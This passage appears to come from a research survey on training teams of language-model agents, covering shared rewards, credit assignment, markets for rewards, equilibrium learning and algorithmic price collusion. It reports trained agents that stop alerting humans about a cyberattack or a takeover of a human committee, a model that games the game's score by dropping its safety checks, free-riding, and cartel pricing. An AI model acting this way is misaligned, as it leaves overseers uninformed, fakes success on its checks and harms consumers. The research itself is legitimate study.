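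A common reward, however, measures the team's result and not any one agent's contribution. An agent that prefers less effort may leave the work to others, which economists call moral hazard in teams. Even an agent without this preference has trouble learning which of its actions helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

### A reward split among n agents

Suppose each of n agents can make an effort that subtracts 1 from its own payoff and adds 3 to the team's reward, which the agents split equally. The effort is always worthwhile for the team, but the agent that makes it gets back only 3/n.

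| Agents in the team | Worker's share of the 3 it adds | Worker's gain after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

If everyone works, each agent ends up with 2, whatever the size of the team. But with four or more agents, splitting the reward creates a new social dilemma, because each agent does better by leaving the work to the others. As a result, nobody works and everyone gets 0.

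Unequal shares don't solve the problem of shirking. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the task as finding a way to pay team members who can observe only the total output, not one another's effort. In a team of four, suppose the total is 12 if everyone works and 9 if one agent shirks. To deter an agent from shirking, its pay must be at least 1 lower when the total is 9 than when it is 12. Since nobody knows who shirked, this must hold for all four agents, so together they can receive at most 12 − 4 = 8 of the 9 units, and at least one unit must go to nobody.

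Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that the principal has to run an incentive scheme whose payments do not add up to the team's output. The principal could, for example, pay each agent 3 if the total reaches 12 and nothing otherwise. If the others worked, an agent who shirked would save 1 in effort but lose the payment of 3. All agents shirking would still be an equilibrium, because one agent working alone could not reach the target.

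An easier solution for the designer of a training environment is to give every agent the full team reward instead of a share. Each effort an agent makes then adds 3 to its own reward and subtracts 1, however many agents there are. Often an agent's own effort subtracts nothing from the agent's reward unless the designer adds a penalty.

A training algorithm can accidentally give an agent an incentive to contribute little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems together. One planned and the other reasoned, and both received the same reward for a correct final answer. During training, the reasoning agent began leaving its turns blank or copying the planner. The pair scored 74.4% on the MATH500 test after training, down from 75.0% before.

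Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a term that divides the training signal by the number of turns. If one run reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn in the shorter run gets twice the weight. Training therefore favours habits that shorten the conversation, including laziness, since runs with a lazy agent were shorter. Removing the term helped but was not enough. They also rewarded each step for how much it influenced the next, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The score then rose to 78.4%.

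### Estimating who earned the reward

A common reward is a noisy signal of each agent's contribution, even when no agent gains by shirking. If nine agents' contributions vary independently and equally, each agent's choices account for only a ninth of the variation in the reward it learns from. A team may succeed despite one agent's bad decision, and training then reinforces that decision.

Many researchers therefore try to estimate each agent's contribution. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists several methods, including difference rewards, which are based on an agent's marginal contribution to the team. In the simplest version, this contribution is the team's result minus the result it would have had without that agent. Difference rewards resemble the payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

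Suppose two agents both find the answer to a problem and the team earns 1. Removing either agent would change nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0, although the team needed one of them. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. The first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 1/2. But an exact calculation for nine agents needs a result for each of 512 possible subteams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, calls even estimates from sampled subteams intractable for teams of industrial size. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and judges what each agent contributed.

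Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure contributions by experiment. If the written record contains everything that later agents read, researchers can replace one message, rerun the rest of the task and compare the final rewards. In training a team of two agents, this method did better than one that used only the shared reward. Each message tested requires extra runs, but only of the part of the task that follows it.

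### The Avalon-M1 recipe

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried to train a team without estimating any member's contribution. Their 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, works as an organisation in which a chief agent, called the CEO, receives the task and hires up to eight specialists. All of them have the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen. They share files, post on a message board and can read one another's full transcripts.

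For each task, the training system makes 16 attempts and adds up the rewards the agents earned in each one. It then compares each total with the average of the 16. If the agents in one attempt earn a total of 0.7 and the average is 0.5, training makes everything they wrote more likely, including the output of an agent that did nothing useful. The only signals aimed at particular steps are small penalties for faulty tool calls and filters for defects such as endless repetition.

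A shared reward gives the agents no reason to work in parallel, because one agent could earn as much by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They favoured environments where partial progress earns partial reward, such as software tasks scored by the share of tests passed. An organisation that divides the work well can earn more before time runs out, but it gets no bonus for finishing early. The researchers also penalised organisations for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the number of hires is not evidence that large teams were useful.

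Training lasted 200 steps and used 147 environments, whose scoring the researchers audited and repaired along the way.

### Better scores, or faster ones

During training, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers the model working alone and with up to two, four or eight hires. After training, the eight-hire organisation beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

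The organisation usually writes several times as much as one agent, so the researchers ran two more comparisons. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and the same model then chose one of their answers. The table gives percentage scores for some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Eight-hire organisation | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
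|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding information) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard set (software) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

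On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, extra tokens alone recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation's main advantage is speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with equal tokens, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times by replaying each run at fixed processing speeds, so server load did not affect them.

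Organisations helped most with work the agents could divide. They generally did not help with coding, although a team with two hires reached 35.3% on SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In KellyBench, a betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the eight-hire organisation lost 23%.

These results show that a common reward can be enough to train a useful team. The researchers did not train a version with individual credit, so we don't know whether that would have worked better. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison. The method needed large batches of runs to get a clear signal, and Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether it would work on its own for hundreds of agents.

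### Leads, reviewers and free riders

The organisations changed their structure during training, although the reward favoured no particular structure. In software-building environments, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Specialists read the lead's transcript 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead was mainly a builder, using production tools twice as often as the other specialists. The share of organisations with peer review also rose, from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues caution that they had imposed a CEO from the start, and that the model may have learned ideas about companies from human text.

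The specialists showed little sign of learning to leave the work to others. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. However, this figure counts plans and offers rather than work done, and output grew slowly with team size. The number of lines of code rose roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one.

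Free riding could produce that pattern, but so could tasks with a fixed end point, where extra agents have little left to add. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended environments and 0.31 in those with a single answer or a fixed specification. This difference favours the second explanation, since the common reward gave agents the same reason to shirk in both.

### Cooperation tests and reports to humans

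A shared reward covers only the team that shares it. At ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, Zarov and colleagues tested how their agents behaved in other games.

In a Public Goods game where players could punish one another, the agents contributed 94% to 97% of their money throughout. Without punishment, contributions rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. In an eight-player Stag Hunt that succeeded only if six joined, the share who joined fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not to self-interest. They also became less spiteful in a game between two teams, where the share of tokens they spent against the other team fell from 56% to about 10%.

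The effect of training therefore depended on whether somebody enforced cooperation. The agents cooperated reliably when somebody did, and less when they had to trust the others. One possible reason is that agents with a common reward get no practice deciding whether to trust someone whose interests differ, but these tests cannot establish that.

The researchers also put the agents in three scenarios where they could take part in something harmful, refuse, or refuse and report it to a human.

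| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent did it | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent did it | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of agents | 53% of agents |

In the safety-report scenario, reporting fell to about 37% and then recovered, and the difference between the first and last measurements was not statistically significant. In the other two scenarios, reporting fell early and stayed low. The agents usually still recognised the problem. At step 200, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 70% of the cyberattack runs, but none did.

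Zarov and colleagues call this organisational insularity. They hypothesise that training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, so the agents became biased towards handling matters internally. They say their experiments do not isolate this cause. A model trained on the same tasks with individual rewards might have changed in the same way, and they cite research in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less when tasks were more complex or other options were available.

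The hypothesis is consistent with economic theory. Under a common reward, each agent takes into account its effects on its teammates, but its effects on outsiders remain externalities. A designer who wants agents to inform outsiders may have to reward that separately, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try.

### Economy of Minds: paying one another

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let agents trade for rewards. Each agent consists of prompts, a fixed bid and some wealth, and all the agents use the same frozen language model. At every step, an agent enters an auction if its prompts lead the model to judge that it can help. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

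Suppose three agents solve a problem worth 10, with bids of 2, 5 and 8.

| Agent, in order of acting | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the system | 5 from the executor | 3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the verifier | 3 |
| Verifier | 8 to the executor | 10 from the environment | 2 |

Only the verifier receives the reward, but the payments pass most of it back to the agents that made success possible. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8, while the planner and executor still make 3 each. They are affected only after the verifier goes bankrupt, when the executor has nobody to pay it 8 and starts to lose money too.

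Agents also pay rent, so one that does nothing eventually goes bankrupt. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions or with mutated copies of rich agents. A new agent bids slightly more than its highest competitor, so the system tries it at least once, and its bid then stays fixed. Agents that bid more than acting is worth go bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids end up close to the value of acting if the same situations recur, payoffs are stable and good new agents keep arriving. The design builds on Eric Baum's Hayek machine from the 1990s. Baum found that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles, and fixed bids also worked best in Qi and colleagues' system.

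On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents that used the small model Llama-3.1-8B and could write only short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, which is below the model's official score of 51.9% without that restriction. The results on financial research are more convincing. The population averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent that had all the tools. Rewriting failed agents mattered more than auctioning the right to act, since the average fell to 26.0% without the corrected agents and to 48.0% without the auction.

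A market penalizes free riding, but it brings back the conflict of interest that a common reward removes. An agent earns what the next agent pays, so it can profit from flawed work that still attracts a high bid. Agents can also collude. Payments within a cartel cancel out, and Qi and colleagues show that a cartel may survive if it does not lose money overall in dealing with outsiders. The experiments changed only the agents' prompts, so they do not show how a model would behave if training under these payments changed its weights.

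### Do language models shirk?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that delegation among language models creates the conditions for moral hazard. A supervising agent cannot see everything its sub-agents have read or done, and their goals may differ from its own. Experiments are needed to establish whether models then act on their private incentives.

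Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave an agent a choice between answering its own question, worth 0.35, and giving up k in reward to uncover a hidden danger to its partner. With a scripted partner, uncovering the danger always led to team success, worth 1 in total. If the agent receives a share α of that total, uncovering the danger increases its own reward only when α exceeds 0.35 + k. When k is 0.2, an agent with a half share would give up 0.55 to get 0.5. A selfish agent would therefore not uncover the danger, although doing so would gain the team 0.45.

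GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol always checked when its share was slightly larger than necessary and never when it was slightly too small. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking reduced its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. But in the full game, without a scripted partner, it checked only 5.6% of the time once the cost reached 0.15, so a designer cannot assume that a model generous in one setting will be generous in another.

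Malenfant also found that a team can succeed without doing the checking the designer wanted. Muse Spark 1.1 revised its own instructions to raise the game's overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed which options were dangerous, success fell to 12.5% under one arrangement and to 0% under another.

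Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, takes situations that look the same but have different hidden dangers, replays them with and without the check, and rewards the check for the difference it makes. All five models tested with this method kept checking wherever the dangers lay, but the three smaller open-weight models still often failed to use the warnings they received.

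## Do trained agents reach the equilibrium the designer planned?

Malenfant's models changed their behaviour close to the point that theory predicted, but they were already trained and could read the payoffs. An agent in training has to learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. Designers usually choose rules that make the behaviour they want an equilibrium, and expect agents to reach it. Critics reply that learning agents may reach a different equilibrium or none at all.

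### Finding an equilibrium can be too hard

In 1951 John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof gives no practical way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proves that finding one in a three-player game is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players.

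PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take very long. One example is finding a dead end in a maze of one-way corridors where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. A walker who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance will eventually reach a room with an entrance but no exit. But if each room's name is a string of 100 bits, the maze can have 2^100 rooms, and the path may be too long for any computer to follow. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

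Daskalakis and colleagues proved their result by building games that do arithmetic. A player's probability of choosing one of two actions represents a number, and other players' best responses add or compare such numbers. A method that quickly found equilibria in all these games would also quickly find the end of every such maze. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but researchers have searched for decades without finding one. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that even finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks as the game grows.

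Training is also a computation, so it cannot reliably find an equilibrium that no fast algorithm can find. Daskalakis and colleagues make the same point about economies, writing that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." But the theorem is about the hardest games. Computers can quickly solve two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a game with a dominant action needs no search. Since the designer chooses the game, the theorem is mainly a reason to choose one whose equilibrium is easy to find.

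### What low-regret learners reach

Many learning algorithms come with a weaker guarantee, which concerns regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the extra payoff it would have got from the best single action, if everyone else had moved exactly as they did:

An agent's regret over T rounds is the highest total payoff it could have received by playing one fixed move in every round, with the others' moves unchanged, minus the total payoff it actually received.

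A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero. If all the players learn this way, their joint play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other distributions.

In rock, paper, scissors, for example, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each player always picks the move that beats the other's last move. If both start with rock, both then play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and every round is a tie. A player that had repeated any single move would have tied once, lost once and won once in each cycle, for the same total of zero, so neither player's regret ever exceeds 1.

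The players cycle through their moves, so each uses every move a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. But they have not reached the equilibrium, because either player could win every round by predicting the cycle. A designer who checked only the move frequencies would miss this. Garrido-Merchán also lists impossibility theorems that rule out any general guarantee that uncoupled learners, which adjust without using one another's payoffs, will reach a Nash equilibrium.

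The definition of regret holds the other players' moves fixed, so it leaves out how an action changes what they do next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from the earlier sections, defecting scores 1 more than cooperating against any given move, so every round of cooperation adds 1 to a player's regret compared with always defecting. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in almost every round, even against tit-for-tat, where it would score more by cooperating. To avoid this, a designer who relies on repetition has to treat the whole repeated match as one game, in which an "action" is a complete strategy.

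When a game has several equilibria, agents may also learn a poor one. Suppose two hunters each get 1 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 0.75 whatever the partner does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is the better equilibrium, but hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than three quarters of the time. Hare is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either. Garrido-Merchán reports that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

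### Steering learners with payments

A designer who knows which equilibrium is best can pay learners to move there. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches repeated play and can pay players but not fine them. In a one-move game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator pays each player who plays its part in the target equilibrium a small amount α, plus 1 if any other player deviates.

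| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Stag, with payments and α = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Hunting stag is now dominant. Once both hunters do it, the mediator no longer has to pay the compensation of 1, only α.

A smaller α reduces the payments but weakens the incentive. A player loses at least α each time it departs from the target, so the share of rounds in which it departs is at most its average regret divided by α. Zhang and colleagues balance payment against distance from the target by setting α in proportion to the square root of average regret. For standard algorithms, the upper bounds on the average payment and on the distance from the target then both shrink as T^(−1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds.

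The mediator's average payment can fall to zero, but a fixed total budget is not enough to guarantee that learners reach the target equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues describe learners that keep their regret low but stay at the wrong equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds, however the mediator spends its budget. The average payment can fall to zero only if the target is already an equilibrium without payments. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so a mediator that could only add payments would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 in every round for as long as it wanted cooperation.

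Training rewards cost the designer nothing, but keeping the final payments small is still useful because the agents then finish training in almost the same game they will face without payments.

Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only what the players did, and not what they would have done in situations that never arose. For any fixed cap on a single payment, Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which steering fails even if the learners have no regret at all. Steering works if the cap can rise with the length of training, but halving the guaranteed limits then takes 256 times as many rounds. The designer of a training environment is better placed than a mediator in a real market, because they can copy the agents and test them in situations that did not arise.

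All this depends on the agents having low regret. Helou's method for learning the right payments makes a similar assumption. Helou cites work showing that without any assumption about how the agent responds, the principal's losses grow in proportion to time. Regret is measured against every available action, including those the agent never tries, and language models leave many actions untried during training.

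### High prices, with or without a threat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) asked whether trained agents that reach a cartel's prices also have the strategies needed to sustain a cartel. In a cartel, competitors keep prices high to share a monopolist's profit. Each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, so a cartel is an equilibrium only if the others would punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable, and high prices alone don't show that they would.

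The main test is a pricing game from economics. Two firms have a cost of 1 per unit and set prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time. Firm i sells

qᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both charge 1.473 and earn about 0.223. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns about 0.337. If one firm then cuts its price by 10%, it earns 0.406 that period and its rival earns 0.237. If the rival matches the cut and both keep the lower price, each earns 0.313. The cheat gains 0.068 once and then loses 0.025 per period, so cheating stops paying after about three periods of lower prices.

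Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that Q-learning agents in this game learned to set high prices and punish undercutting. Tran and Yu repeated the experiment and also found punishment. One period after a firm undercut its rival, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much, and undercutting lost the firm money. These agents also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual pattern.

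In the trading game, two informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others trade at random. A market maker sees only total orders and sets a higher price when there is more buying. Each informed trader wants to trade a lot, but heavy trading moves the price against both. When market depth, which measures the amount of random trading, is 1, each informed trader in the Nash equilibrium orders 0.71 units per unit of value. Members of a cartel would each order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

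Tran and Yu test for punishment by copying a running market, including the agents' histories and future random numbers. In one copy, they force an agent to cheat for a single period, for example by cutting its price by 10%. They then let both copies continue and compare the rival's behaviour. If the cheating agent cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63, and the rival goes to 1.63 in that copy but stays at 1.81 in the other, the rival has matched the cut in full. A firm that cared only about current profit would match about 0.3 to 0.4 of a cut, so they count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cheating agent does not profit.

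They also change the currency, multiplying all costs and prices by ten. Every equilibrium scales with the currency, but a fixed habit may not. As a further check, they confirm that the test detects punishment by language models instructed to punish.

### What each training partner taught

Most of the agents were trained from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Training compared eight runs of the same market and reinforced choices that led to more current and future profit than the average across those runs. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. The table shows the results of two copies of a trained agent playing each other. The last column is the cheat's gain or loss over nine periods, as a share of one period's Nash profit.

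| Training partner | Usual price | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 1.50 | None | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | None | +0.39 |
| Cheater (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | Full match | −0.18 |

The agent trained by self-play learned a fixed markup, charging its cost plus 0.50 in all but 2 of 8,000 decisions, which is close to the Nash price. When the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the agent still added only 0.50. Its profits fell to about a ninth of the Nash level. During self-play, copies of the agent had never systematically undercut each other, so it had no incentive to track its rival's price.

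In trading too, self-play left the model with a habit, which was to order exactly the value shown in its prompt, whether or not it had a rival. This habit earned 1.15 times the Nash profit in a market of depth 2, as much as a cartel would, but only 0.30 times at depth 1. Someone who looked only at profits in the deeper market would have reported collusion. Q-learning traders also appeared to collude because of a flaw in their learning. Random price movements made large orders look bad, so the agents stopped trying them.

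The tit-for-tat partner started at the monopoly price and then copied the agent's previous price. An agent that took later periods into account learned to keep its price high, because the partner would match any cut. But the partner never cut first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut and did not learn to punish one. Two copies of the agent charged high prices and earned 1.50 times the Nash profit. These prices were not an equilibrium, because either copy could have profited by undercutting the other. All three training runs gave this result.

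The cheating partner charged the monopoly price in about half of the periods and 10% to 25% less in the rest. The agent learned to match these cuts. Two copies of this agent earned about as much as the pair trained against tit-for-tat, but they matched each other's cuts, which could make cheating unprofitable. In four of nine runs, the copies kept prices high and a 10% cut lost money, though only barely in two of them. In three other runs, prices stayed high but the cut was profitable. In the other two, the copies drove prices down to cost or below.

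This enforcement was also weak against small price cuts. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them. The agents were charging 2.00, above the monopoly price, so a small matched cut moved both firms closer to the most profitable price.

### Why agents did not learn the price war

The cheating partner stopped cheating for ten periods if the agent answered a cheat with a price at least 0.1 below both the cheat's price and the Nash price. This price war cost the agent 27% of a period's Nash profit, but answering every cheat this way would earn 5% more than matching over a 16-period episode. None of the language models learned to do this without help.

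The agent failed to learn price wars because it rarely tried them, not because the profits came later. Tran and Yu calculated that a price war early in an episode would have raised the agent's later profits by about one period's Nash profit compared with matching the rival's cut, enough for training to reinforce it strongly. But in each of the nine runs, the agent tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. To match a cut, the agent only has to copy its rival's last price from the prompt, but the price for a war doesn't appear there. Once the agent makes the same choice in all eight attempts in a group, training has no difference between them to reinforce.

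Three further experiments support this explanation. Q-learning agents that tried every price did learn the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's answers with a price war and trained on it as if the model had chosen it, the model learned the war in all four runs. The model did not learn it when they forced the same wars but left them out of the training update.

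The agents often failed to generalise the forced lesson. In three of the four runs, they later waged the price war only in situations like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. At 2.00, the price where their copies settled, they responded to a 10% cut only by matching it once, and the agent that made the cut profited. A designer who inserts rare actions into training must therefore vary the situations in which they occur.

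### Consequences for the four views

The way an equilibrium supports the desired behaviour matters to designers who change the rules. Repetition relies on an agent punishing others at a loss to itself, which the language models rarely tried. A contract that transfers reward immediately after an action requires much less exploration. This may be one reason contracts beat repetition in *CoopEval*, although the models there were not learning. Designers can also steer learners with payments, as long as they try enough actions to have low regret.

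A planner that learns to set tax rates may choose rates that work only until some agent finds a profitable way to avoid the tax. Zheng and colleagues varied the rates, which exposes agents to more rules but does not ensure that they try every response. Forcing some simulated workers to try rare forms of avoidance would be a stronger test than training them for longer without changing how they explore.

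The results best support the view that co-players matter most. With the same model and the same pricing game, changing the partner changed what the agent learned. The results also show that a partner that punishes does not necessarily teach an agent to punish. A population trained only against reliable punishers might behave well until one member cheated. A mixed pool creates more situations to learn from, but training cannot reinforce a response that agents never try. Agents can also lose useful behaviour with further training. Tran and Yu took one agent that had learned to match price cuts and trained it in self-play for 50 more rounds. Its copies still matched a cut at first, but the lower prices no longer lasted and a 10% cut became profitable.

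Two firms with a common reward would look for the monopoly price without needing to threaten each other. But they must still explore, and a team whose attempts all earn the same total gets no signal about what else it could do. There may also be several equally good ways to divide the work. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the team as a single agent gives the right value for the best plan but doesn't determine which plan each member will follow. Trading for rewards also depends on exploration, since Qi and colleagues' proof about bids assumes that good new agents keep arriving.

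How far these findings extend to current models is uncertain. Tran and Yu trained models of only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, for at most a few hundred updates, in two-player games. Size alone may not improve exploration, since four larger untrained Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tried the price war only twice in 31,543 responses to a cheat. But GPT-5.5, which reasoned before acting and had no training in the game, ordered almost exactly the Nash amount in the trading market, both alone and with one or two rivals.

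GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full without any such training, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Observing how models respond to a forced price cut is a better test than reading what they write, since several open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in their pricing notes but never retaliated. A designer may not know a trained agent's preferences or capabilities, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers a theory of mechanisms for that case.

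To settle the main disagreement, researchers could train models of several sizes, including large reasoning models, in the pricing game and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They would independently vary the rules (with and without contracts or steering payments), the partners (copies or a mixed pool) and exploration (ordinary training or training with rare actions inserted in many situations). Each combination would need dozens of runs, since four successes in nine runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

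The researchers would then freeze the agents and force cheats of different sizes, with co-players the agents had not trained with and in a different currency. They would also train a new agent against each frozen one to see how much a better strategy could earn. If the new agents could gain almost nothing against large models that had explored enough, whichever partners those models had trained with, designers could rely on equilibrium predictions. If the training partners still determined the result at every model size, designers would have to choose the training population as carefully as the rules.

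## What makes an environment a good test of cooperation or strategy

An agent can get a high score in a multi-agent environment without cooperating or thinking strategically. Littman attributed one of his Q-learners' good results to luck, and Tran and Yu's traders earned cartel-level profits out of habit. A language model may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from the many texts about it. Almost any policy also does well against a weak enough opponent.

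A team with a shared reward can score well even when only one member works. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained pairs of small language models to play Overcooked, a kitchen game where both cooks earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. In one layout, each half of the kitchen contained everything a cook needed. Training raised deliveries from zero to between 6.2 and 7.3 per game, depending on the model, but one cook learned to run the whole kitchen while the other stood idle. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, where apples regrow only if the agents leave some on the patch, the agents learned to keep many more patches alive, but their reward hardly changed.

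Mao and Perrault used a second kitchen as a control. The ingredients were on one side of a counter and the pots and serving window were on the other, so the cooks could deliver a soup only by passing things across. The number of deliveries in that layout therefore does measure joint work.

### What a test needs

The divided kitchen tests whether agents can coordinate, but not whether they would cooperate when doing so lowers their own payoff. Testing that requires an environment where the agents' interests conflict.

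The best strategy in the environment should also depend on the partner. If one strategy is best against everybody, an agent that uses it gets the top score without paying any attention to its partner. The table gives an agent's total payoff against each of three partners over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections.

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Total |
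|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Always defects | 30 | 10 | 12 | 52 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 20 | 9 | 20 | 49 |
| Best reply to each partner | 30 | 10 | 21 | 61 |

No fixed habit scores the full 61. The test still favours defection, because one of the three partners never retaliates. With a second tit-for-tat partner, the totals become 60 for always cooperating, 64 for always defecting and 69 for tit-for-tat. This changes the ranking, so which agent looks best depends partly on the choice of partners.

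The test should use held-out co-players, because an agent that had trained with these partners could have memorised a reply to each. It also needs a known reference payoff, shown in the bottom row of the table, so that readers can tell whether 52 is a good score.

Finally, the result should hold when the wording or units change. Tran and Yu changed the currency, in addition to forcing price cuts, and found that what had looked like equilibrium play was a pricing habit. Mao and Perrault had models choose actions from a lettered menu and shuffled the letters at every decision, because language models have a strong bias towards option A.

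### Checking for a dilemma with a Schelling diagram

In a two-player matrix game, you can find the conflict of interest by comparing four cells. A world with rivers, orchards and hundreds of time steps has no such table, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1973. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that the diagram plots a player's payoff for each choice, cooperating or defecting, against the number of other players who cooperate.

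Suppose five players have 10 coins each, and each player either puts all 10 into a common pool or keeps them. The pool doubles, and the players share it equally, so every contribution gives each player 4 coins. If ℓ of the other players contribute, a player gets

C(ℓ) = 4(ℓ + 1) for contributing, and D(ℓ) = 10 + 4ℓ for keeping the coins.

| Other players who contribute (ℓ) | Payoff for contributing, C(ℓ) | Payoff for keeping, D(ℓ) |
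|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 |

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition of a social dilemma in such worlds, with three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect (here, 20 against 10). A player must also do better when everyone cooperates than when they are the only cooperator (20 against 4). Finally, defecting must pay more than cooperating either when few others cooperate (called fear) or when many do (called greed). This game has both, because keeping the coins always pays 6 more than contributing them. With three contributors, each does better than if nobody contributed (12 against 10). The review calls this number the minimum viable coalition size, and a larger minimum generally makes a dilemma harder to resolve.

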